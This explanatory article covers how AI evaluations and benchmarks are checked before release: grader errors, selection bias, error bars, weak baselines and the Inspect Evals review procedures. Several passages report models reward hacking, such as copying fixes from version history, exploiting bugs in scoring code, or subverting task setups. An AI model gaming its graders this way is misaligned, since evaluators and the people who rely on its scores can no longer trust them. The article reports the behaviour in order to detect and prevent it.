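# How AI labs check evaluation tools and findings before releasing them

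## What is checked before release, and by whom

An evaluation gives an AI model tasks and scores what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks that others can reuse. AI companies evaluate their own models. Independent organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also evaluate them. These groups publish the code, the results or both, often within days or weeks of getting them. Customers, forecasters and the companies themselves rely on the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes such results as an input to the company's deployment and safety decisions.

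An error in the code or the write-up spreads with the results unless someone catches it before release. People call most of the checks that might catch it "review", but who does the checking and what they check vary a good deal.

### The parts of an evaluation

SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because it is simple and several groups have examined it closely. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 problems, each built from an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to that code. Tests the model has not seen then check the change. Some fail on the old code and pass once a correct fix is in place. Others pass both before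 and after the fix, and are included to catch damage elsewhere. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

The task is what the model has to do, which here means the issue text and the accompanying code. A task can leave out something the model needs to know. One benchmark problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library whose developers had addressed three issues in a single change. The task text describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models in OpenAI's runs often fixed the issue described and still failed.

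The harness is the code that runs the model on the tasks, supplies its tools and records the results. Its settings, and those of the machines it runs on, can change a score even when the model stays the same. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building software from source, under six different limits on computing resources. The loosest setting scored 6 percentage points above the strictest, under which the system killed any run that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. Up to about three times the allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that, the model could try heavier methods that the strict limit had ruled out, so the benchmark became, in effect, a different test. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

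The grader is the test, script or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Its false-reject rate is the share of successes it marks as failures, and its false-accept rate is the share of failed attempts it marks as successes. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails on import. False accepts happen when tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

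A transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during one attempt, is useful only if someone reads it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful bug fix gets the same score whether the agent understood the bug or copied the patch from the project's version history. Copying the patch is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing the task. To recognise it, a reader needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions. A transcript may lack some of those instructions, because they come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that serves the model. Transcripts can also run to thousands of steps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes in *Analyzing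 Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it has used AI tools to find cheating in its own evaluations.

A score calculated from passes and failures can look more exact than it is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers base their scores on a single run per task. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so an announced gain of two or three points may only reflect variation between runs. Scores are also uncertain because the questions are only a sample of those an evaluator might have asked. In an example from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its performance on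 similar questions, so a rival that gets 87 right would not be clearly better.

The last thing to check is the headline claim, the sentence that goes into the title or the summary. If a model scores 60%, that sentence should say that its changes passed the hidden tests on 60% of these problems, not that it can resolve 60% of real software issues. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between passing the tests and being accepted into a project ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed code changes). METR had four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, judge 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this inconsistency.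 Even after that adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025. The agents also had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit on what they can do.

METR's result concerns construct validity, which is how well an evaluation measures the ability or tendency that its authors say it measures. The same tests may be a decent guide to whether a change works but a poor one to whether the project would want it. Construct validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the test, and sometimes the easiest fix is to rewrite the claim. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a related confusion between a criterion, such as correctness, and the metric that stands in for it.

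Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. In the cases Kirgis and colleagues gathered, adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a larger gain, but it combines elicitation with bug fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found faults including a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the scaffold was made less constrained. Only the scaffold change counts as elicitation, and Anthropic doesn't report its effect separately. Evaluators can also take elicitation too far by tuning their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. *Best Practice* (2026),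 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists this among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

### Six checks that people call review

In code review, someone, usually a colleague, reads the evaluation code to check that it does what it is meant to do. This happens before the main run or, when time is short, after it. Reading misses many faults, and some appear only when the code runs. Anthropic found its memory-limit problem because its Terminal-Bench scores disagreed with the public leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing on infrastructure errors. Because some faults appear only at runtime, Anthropic also recommends having a reference solution for each task, which is an answer known to work. If the grader rejects that answer, either the grader or the task is faulty.

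In a methodology review, a reviewer checks whether the design, data and analysis can support the conclusion, assuming the code works. The reviewer needs to know statistics or the subject of the test, and mostly reads a plan or draft rather than code. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "methodology review" to mean a check by outside assessors.) The review is most useful early, while the design can still change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which a team writes down, reviews and approves its experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before it sets up the model for testing. A reviewer who first sees the design alongside the results can still object, but by then the team has spent its budget and may like the result.

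Claim review can't start until the numbers are final and there is a draft to compare with them. The reviewer, often a colleague from another project, checks that titles, summaries and charts claim no more than the results support. This can be quick and doesn't require access to the code. It would not catch the `get_annotation` fault, but it should catch an overstated claim such as "resolves 60% of real software issues".

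For publication approval, managers, lawyers, security staff or a communications team see the finished text and decide whether the organisation will release it. They weigh accuracy alongside secrecy, law and reputation. Some reasons for withholding material are good. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators not to publish datasets with dangerous content, methods for getting round a model's safeguards, or whole test sets that could end up in the training data of later models. It suggests sharing more with trusted government bodies and with the developer. An inaccurate paper can still be approved, so approval is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

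Authors may also invite outside reviewers, such as academics or staff of another evaluation organisation. These reviewers see what the authors choose to send, which might be only a draft or might include transcripts and access to the model. They usually work to the authors' release date. They can supply expertise that the team lacks and have less at stake in the result, but the authors select them and can ignore their comments.

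In journal or conference peer review, someone outside the authors' organisation chooses the reviewers and can reject the work. The reviewers, usually anonymous academics, read the manuscript and perhaps some of the code. The process commonly takes months, and the authors have often posted the paper online before it ends. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. All the papers had passed peer review, but almost all had a weakness in how they defined what they measured, chose tasks, scored them or drew conclusions. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity. The study had no rejected papers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much worse benchmark papers would be without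 peer review.

### Releasing a tool and releasing a finding

Faults in a released evaluation tool can affect the results of everyone who uses it. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified unusually thoroughly before release. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the whole set, because the auditors had picked problems that models tend to fail. But even if the other 362 problems were faultless, about 82 of the 500, or one in six, were defective. By then, developers were routinely reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in their model announcements. OpenAI advised them to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted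 the advice.

How much an inherited fault matters depends on what people use the tool for. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their corrections raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. The faulty version was therefore nearly as good for choosing between agents, but it substantially understated how much of this work agents can do.

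Findings spread by citation, and most people who cite METR's "roughly half" will repeat the figure without hiring maintainers to check it. If METR had to correct it, the old number would stay in their texts until each of them noticed. A tool has version numbers, and its users can rerun it after a fix, although published scores from the old version remain. Code review therefore matters most for a tool, and claim review for a finding. Many releases include both, such as a new benchmark published with a table of results.

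Much of this work is published outside journals. The OpenAI audits, the METR study and Anthropic's experiments with computing resources all appeared on the organisations' own websites. Other results appear on blogs or on preprint servers, which post papers without peer review. People still act on these results. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed the method in Anthropic's post when they set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Had the post been mistaken, they could have followed it too, and Anthropic's staff would have been the last people able to stop the mistake before it reached them. Guidance for people in that position is recent. Public checklists exist, but CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices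 as "only beginning to emerge".

Authors who publish before the checks are complete can attach a provisional label, such as "experimental", "beta", "preliminary" or "rough notes", to tell readers that the work is unfinished or less checked. Whether that is good enough depends on what labs do before release, how often unchecked work misleads, whether its results tend to be too high or too low, and what, if anything, readers do differently when they see the label.

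## Why unchecked results are often too high, and sometimes too low

Mistakes can raise or lower a score. Several mechanisms make the ones that raise it more likely to be published, and a few have the opposite effect, so the errors don't cancel out over many results the way random ones roughly would. Simple arithmetic gives the size of most of these effects once the inputs are known, but not how common each error is. The error rates in the worked examples below are therefore illustrations unless a source measured them.

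### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share *s* of its tasks. Let *r* be the grader's false-reject rate (successes marked as failures) and *a* its false-accept rate (failures marked as successes). The passes then consist of the successes that the grader recognises and the failures that it lets through:

observed score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

With *a* = 10% and *r* = 5%, the formula gives these results:

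| True score | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 points | 9.5 points | 14.25% |
| 30% | 28.5 points | 7 points | 35.5% |
| 66.7% | 63.3 points | 3.3 points | 66.7% |
| 90% | 85.5 points | 1 point | 86.5% |

The weakest model gains the most because it has the most failures that the grader can wrongly accept. Its score nearly triples, and two thirds of its passes are false. The gap between the first two models also shrinks, from 25 points to about 21.

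*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction at a true score of *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is two thirds here. The grader's scores are too high below that point and too low above it. In the paper's own example, a language model grader has *a* = 30% and *r* = 10%, so a model that never succeeded would still score 30%.

To check for this, the evaluator can have people grade a sample of the same answers, use their grades to estimate *a* and *r*, and then solve the formula for *s* by subtracting *a* from the observed score and dividing by 1 − *a* − *r*. Lee and colleagues estimate that, for the grader in their example and a raw score of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test questions.

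*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used a language model to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. Correcting for its errors barely changed a raw match rate of around 20% but mattered more for rates of 5 to 8%. By the formula, a raw rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%.

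*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correction becomes unstable when the grader is only weakly informative, because the divisor 1 − *a* − *r* is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an AI judge flagged no defects in a batch of work by transaction-handling agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Reweighting could not have recovered those defects because there were no flags to reweight.

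### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends partly on luck because the tasks are only a sample. On average, this luck doesn't push scores up or down, but picking the highest of several scores favors those that luck raised, so the chosen score tends to be too high.

Suppose a team tries ten variants of an agent on 200 tasks, and every variant has a true score of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200). The best of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so the team should expect the top variant to score about 55% instead of 50%. In practice, variants of one system tend to fail on the same tasks, which reduces this excess. If they share half of the chance variance, it falls to just under 4 points.

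*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a multiplier of 1.03 standard errors for the best of four candidates and 1.77 for the best of sixteen. It also measures the effect when the same questions are reused for many rounds of selection. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the program kept the best version if it beat the current one. The final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

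Public leaderboards have the same problem even if every entrant submits one honest result. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ranked 173 entries again each time. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the two leaders' tied score of 79.2%. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top score.

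Private testing makes it worse, because a developer can try many variants and publish only the best score. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested before launching Llama 4. To see what luck alone could do, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, well within each other's margins of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, so part of the gain from choosing the best of 27 may be genuine. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on that leaderboard.

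A methodology reviewer can expose this by asking the team how many variants it tried, then having it rescore the winner on tasks that weren't used to make the choice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rescoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The new tasks must also be missing from the model's training data. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret data prevents memorised answers from inflating a score, but as Xu and colleagues point out, a variant can still win by luck.

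### What the error bars cover

Readers could see the risk of much of this from error bars if evaluators calculated them correctly. A common mistake is to treat repeated attempts at one question as independent evidence. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 questions and always gives the same answer to a given question. The 1,000 results give no more information about how the model would do on similar questions than 100 results would, so the correct standard error is about 3.2 times the one calculated by treating all 1,000 as independent. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites work by Miller that found differences of more than threefold in real evaluations.

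The right calculation depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of the same kind that it might have included. If a model always repeats its answers, one attempt per question is enough to determine its benchmark accuracy, but its generalized accuracy is much less certain. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider class of questions.

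Keller and colleagues tested a third method on 22 models and three benchmarks. Their generalized linear mixed model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and uses both to predict the results. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual formula (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The mixed model narrows the bars for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. Reviewers can also use its difficulty estimates to find questions that may be faulty.

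More data can narrow the error bar on a result, but it doesn't fix a bad grader, so the result can still be wrong. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical validity, which is whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, from three other kinds of validity, including construct validity.

### Models that exploit the grader

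The grader formula treats *a* as a fixed property of the grader, an assumption that fails when models reward hack. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models getting "impossibly high scores" by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the task setup. When a model does this, a flaw that would otherwise rarely affect results regularly produces passes.

Two models could each solve 30% of the tasks and still get very different scores. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions from both (*r* = 5%). If the first model makes ordinary mistakes and the grader accepts 10% of them, it scores 35.5%. If the second finds a loophole that gets 40% of its failures accepted, it scores 56.5%. The leaderboard would then show a 21-point gap between two equally capable models.

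The second score would still be far too high if evaluators corrected it with an *a* measured on the first model's answers. Evaluators who reuse one set of human labels for several models assume that the grader errs at the same rate on all of them, and this assumption is weakest for a new, more capable model. NIST notes that the problem is particularly acute for agents, because the scoring has to hold up even if the agent being tested tries to subvert it.

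Before release, someone should read transcripts of successful attempts, starting with any that look implausibly fast or good. A code reviewer can also try to pass the evaluation without doing the task, for example by submitting an empty answer or editing the test files. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, learned of such a loophole only after publishing speed-ups for its code-writing system in 2025.

### Weak baselines

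Many findings are differences in score, such as the number of points by which a new method beats an old one. Anything that lowers the old method's score increases the reported difference, even if the new method's score is right.

For example, developers of new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, have often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that changing one setting, the learning rate, in a widely copied AdamW recipe could by itself double the training speed of a small model. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals by the same procedure. No rival trained more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest model size they tested.

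*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), however, reports a newer method with a 20–30% speed-up over AdamW at the same model size. The gap grew with longer training.

Some reported gains in mathematical reasoning also seem too large because the starting model was scored too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its answers. In most of them, the reported score of the model before training was well below its official score or its score in standardized tests. In quite a few, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when run properly. One of the seven reported a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards, against 28.8 from rewards for correct answers. If training mostly teaches a model the expected answer format, better prompts and answer parsing could produce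 much of the gain without training.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran many such models under the same conditions. They found no statistically significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. Other gains remained in the rerun. DeepScaleR, built from the same starting model, scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 28.7% for the original, and reinforcement learning also gave significant gains on some less-trained starting models. These two critiques are not independent, since Ameya Prabhu worked on both and the first uses the second's scores for comparison. They also concern small models, mostly of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

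Nobody seems to have a good figure for how common weak baselines are in language-model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's review of 76 papers in a neighbouring field, all claiming that machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than standard methods. Sixty of them understated the standard methods' performance. Checking a baseline before release takes little effort compared with the experiment. A methodology reviewer compares the baseline with its published score and asks whether the team spent as much effort tuning it as tuning the new method.

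### Looking harder at bad news

Developers look for a bug when a promising system scores badly, but start writing up the result without that check when it scores well. This can bias results upward even when everyone is honest. Hochlehnert and colleagues open their paper with Richard Feynman's warning that "you must not fool yourself, and you are the easiest person to fool".

Suppose 100 evaluations have one bug each. Half of the bugs add 4 points to the result and half subtract 4, so the average error is zero. If researchers then find and fix 80% of the bugs that lower their results but only 20% of those that raise them, 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second remain, and the average result is 1.2 points too high. Although every correction was right and fewer bugs remain, the average is less accurate than if the researchers had checked nothing.

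The 80% and 20% are invented, and the real figures would be hard to get because teams rarely record when they didn't look for bugs. But the pattern is familiar. Anthropic, for example, repaired CORE-Bench after a first score of 42%, and might not have checked the grader if the score had been 95%. Audits can be biased in the same way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that its model often failed, so it was more likely to find correct answers that the tests reject than wrong answers that they accept.

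The remedy is to choose the list of checks before anyone sees a score and apply it whatever the score is. Reviewers should read a random sample of passes as well as failures. Preregistration also helps because it records which analysis the team meant to run.

### Errors that lower scores

Some tasks are impossible as supplied because a package won't install, a web page no longer exists, or the machine runs out of memory. If 10% of tasks are broken, no model can score above 90%, and a model that solves 80% of the working tasks scores 72%. Stronger models lose more percentage points because they would have solved more of the broken tasks.

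Graders also reject correct work, as the Pylint test did when it required a function name that the task never gave. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) mentions a similar fault, in which the task omits a file path that the grader assumes, so the model has to guess it. Running a reference solution exposes many broken environments, but it may miss this fault because the solution's author knew the path. To catch it, a reviewer has to read failed attempts and check whether the instructions allowed them.

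Poor elicitation is harder to notice because nothing crashes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low limits on answer length cut models off before they finished, and that leaving out the chat template, the formatting used in a model's training, lowered the scores of instruction-trained models. In both cases, the evaluator sees an ordinary wrong answer. Evaluators can check for this by counting how many answers hit the length limit, comparing the score with the developer's own, and letting someone outside the team try to improve the score on separate practice tasks.

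The same evaluation can contain errors that raise scores and errors that lower them. Suppose the grader from the table is used on a benchmark where 10% of the tasks are broken and always count as failures. A model that solves 30% of the working tasks then scores 32%, close to the truth, while one that solves 80% scores 70%. Whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low overall depends on how often each fault occurs, and it takes an audit to find that out.

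### When a low score is the dangerous error

A test that underestimates a coding agent mostly hurts the company advertising it, but one that underestimates a model's ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a network can endanger other people. El Filali and Bedar adopt a definition of evaluations as tests that give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. If the score is too low, that warning comes late or not at all.

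Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on at least 50% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. A model can do 60% of them, but 20 of the tasks crash and count as failures, so it scores 48% and the developer releases it without the safeguards. If the developer had reported crashed tasks separately, it would have seen that the model passed 48 of the 80 working tasks, or 60%.

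A score that is too high can also do harm here. It can delay a release or lead to safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore the tests. But people usually recheck a high score, while they tend to stop investigating after a reassuring one. Users may later draw out more capability with better prompts and tools than the evaluators had. Uneven scrutiny also favors low scores here, because a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to search for bugs in a result suggesting that the model is harmless.

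Claim reviewers can check whether the text overstates "the model failed our tests" as "the model cannot do this". A model can fail because the harness is broken, so the stronger claim needs evidence that the tasks worked and that the evaluators seriously tried to elicit the capability. For tests of safeguards, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, the dangerous error is a score that is too high. A grader that mistakes partial compliance for refusal would produce this error.

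## Written procedures for checking evaluation code and reports

Several organisations have published procedures that include the checks described so far. Readers can learn from these what the organisations think a careful team should do, and sometimes how much work that takes. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone followed a procedure, or how many errors it caught, unless following it leaves a record they can read.

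The fullest published procedure comes from Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. AISI said in 2026 that the collection had more than 200 evaluations, which run on Inspect, its free software for testing models. METR also builds its own evaluations on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, switched to Inspect from its in-house framework after a three-month trial. A fault in Inspect could therefore affect several organisations' results at once.

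Most contributors to the collection were porting a benchmark, which means rewriting someone else's published test to run on Inspect. The procedure therefore had to establish that the benchmark was worth including and that the new code reproduced it.

### What contributors had to submit

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required three kinds of document with each new evaluation: a summary of its overall quality, a validity report, and an analysis of transcripts for each model tested. The validity report covered the evaluation's name, data and scoring. Checking the name matters because it implies a claim about what the benchmark measures, and many people will know the benchmark only by its name. For example, a test of one-line Python fixes should fail this check if it is called "Software Engineering".

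If an evaluation produced more than 100 transcripts, contributors could analyse a random 100 of them. A random sample includes successes as well as failures, but it can still miss rare faults. If 3% of attempts involve reward hacking, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one such attempt, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to 63%. Even when the sample includes a hack, the reader may not recognise it.

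The checklist separates checks that an AI agent can run from checks that a person must make. The agent checks whatever it can by reading the code and comparing it with the collection's conventions, such as whether the scoring code has tests. It also searches for comments like "ported from" and confirms that any copied code carries the right licence notice. None of these checks involves running the evaluation or using information from outside the repository.

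In practice the division is less sharp, because the maintainers also recommend using agents to draft the validity report and the transcript analysis. They say doing all this by hand is "quite a lot of work" and encourage contributors to spot-check and correct what the agents write. Spot checks matter because an AI reviewer can miss every fault in a batch, as the judge in *Catching One in Five* did. The agents also keep a file of points they are unsure about, which contributors can check first.

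Finally, a human maintainer read the code, usually within a few days, asked for fixes and added the evaluation to the collection when satisfied. The three documents went into the repository with the code, and the validity report's folder name included the evaluation's version number, so outsiders could see whether a contributor had produced the documents and which version they described, but not how carefully anyone had read them.

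### Faults the code standards target

Some of the detailed rules address faults that a reviewer could easily overlook. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes one that appears only when each task is attempted several times. Inspect averages the main score over the attempts, but not numbers that the programmer has stored elsewhere in the record. A custom metric that uses those numbers works in a quick test with one attempt per task but goes wrong in the full run.

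Another rule is that programmers should let most errors stop the program, because "failing fast is better than silently running broken code". Code that catches an error and continues may record a crashed task as a failure by the model, as in the earlier example of the hacking tasks.

Programmers should also tie each evaluation to a fixed version of its dataset, so that a change by the dataset's owner can't alter the benchmark unnoticed. They should write a "gold solver", a program that submits reference solutions to the grader. If a task has a time or step limit, they should have a capable model attempt it to see how much time or how many steps it uses.

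When a language model does the grading, the advice is to begin with 50 to 100 answers labelled by people or by a stronger judge. A program then estimates how the judge's scores relate to those labels and calculates corrected scores with confidence intervals. If the intervals are too wide to tell the systems apart, the evaluator collects more labels. Lee and colleagues' estimate of about 200 labels suggests that many evaluators will need more than the initial set.

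The collection's guidance also covered work done before coding. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, which the maintainers now call a legacy document, invites contributors to post their plans and open questions for an early "design review". It says they should work out what a trivial agent would score by guessing or submitting empty answers, and keep a dated log of design decisions, with the reason for each and its likely effect on results. It also says the collection aims to be compatible with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, an outside list of checks for benchmarks that test agents.

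### Comparing a port with the original

The most direct test of a ported evaluation is to run a model on it and compare the score with the published one. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe doing this during their first eight months maintaining the collection, when it held just over 70 evaluations. They expected a port to score within 5% of the original and investigated when it didn't. They often had to investigate because benchmark creators tend not to publish the exact model settings behind their scores.

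Contributors were supposed to run the comparison on the whole dataset when they could, but because of cost, many used a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that using a subset adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

Noise can make the comparison almost useless for detecting small faults. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the published score is 50%, and a contributor tests a port on 50 questions chosen at random. If the tolerance means 5 percentage points, the port passes when the model gets between 23 and 27 questions right. A perfect port would pass about 52% of the time, and a port with a bug that lowers the true score to 45% would pass about 42% of the time, so a pass is very weak evidence that the bug is absent. The comparison is much better at catching large faults, since a port with a bug that cut the score to 20% would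 almost never pass.

Comparing the two versions question by question would be more sensitive, because question difficulty would then affect both scores equally. Abbas and colleagues recommend such paired comparisons for telling two models apart. Checking a port this way would require the original authors to have published their results for each question.

A close match shows only that the port behaves like the original. Abbas and colleagues list "buggy reference implementations" among the obstacles they met, and an exact copy of a faulty grader would closely match its scores. A faithful port of SWE-bench Verified, for example, would include the Pylint test that rejects correct fixes. To find such faults, a person has to read the tasks and transcripts.

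Volunteers did much of that reading. They worked in five-week groups, with one project manager overseeing five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any coding, and pairs of volunteers then tested each other's work. Reviewers read logs to check that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks. On hard agent benchmarks, where a model might fail every task and leave no score to compare, contributors had to look through the failures for obvious faults in the tools.

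The automated tests covered only basic functions at the time. People did the other checks by hand and had to repeat them whenever an evaluation changed, which Abbas and colleagues call a "substantial overhead". AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the funder Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteers. The paper doesn't report how long each review took or how many errors reviewers found, so readers can't tell which parts of the process were worth the time.

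### The collection stops taking new code

Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations. According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, developers can add theirs to a register instead. The old code standards and checklist are now part of a template from Generality Labs for people writing their own evaluations. The maintainers call them "useful as a self-review tool" but no longer enforce them. The checklist does not mention this change and still describes the checks as compulsory for new submissions.

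The maintainers still review bug fixes and updates to evaluations already in the collection. Contributors must write tests for any significant change in logic and run the evaluation on a few examples. If the change could affect results, they should raise the version number so that people don't compare scores from before and after the change as if the test were the same. An AI system reviews the change first, and then a person does, usually within a couple of days. Contributors may use AI to write code but must review and test it themselves before submitting it. The maintainers warn that their reviewers "aren't able to find and fix all issues".

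The template's automatic checks cover things such as formatting and data types. By default, they don't run the evaluation's own tests, on the assumption that developers run those on their own machines. The main collection, by contrast, runs its tests automatically and repeats the slow ones every night. Developers who build on the template can add the same checks.

Inspect Evals gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is the amount of work that review required. AI agents have made it much quicker to write an evaluation, but a human maintainer still had to do the final review of each submission, and every accepted evaluation had to be kept working as models and datasets changed. The maintainers may also have had other reasons, such as wanting authors to stay responsible for their own code. An evaluation listed in the register hasn't necessarily met the standards that the collection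 used to enforce.

AISI has also published the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, in which Black, Arbeid and colleagues set minimum requirements for adding an evaluation to the institute's tests of autonomous systems. The first requirement is that the evaluation use Inspect. The Inspect Evals maintainers followed this standard. Abbas and colleagues write that contributors must test any custom tools and scoring code, and check that the evaluation can still fetch outside resources such as datasets.

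In June 2026 the institute released a broader guide, the AISI Engineering Playbook. Judging by AISI's overview, most of it concerns infrastructure: isolating untrusted code, managing and auditing calls to model providers, and finding enough computing power to host large models. Good infrastructure prevents some faults that reviewers would otherwise have to find, such as runs that crash for lack of memory, but a team that follows the infrastructure advice could still draw a conclusion that its results don't support.

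### Guidance from governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, completed around a July meeting in Seoul, as the network's first on best practice. The guidance covers tests that software or a language model scores automatically. It does not cover building new evaluations, testing agents or interpreting results, although its authors say that many of the practices also suit agents.

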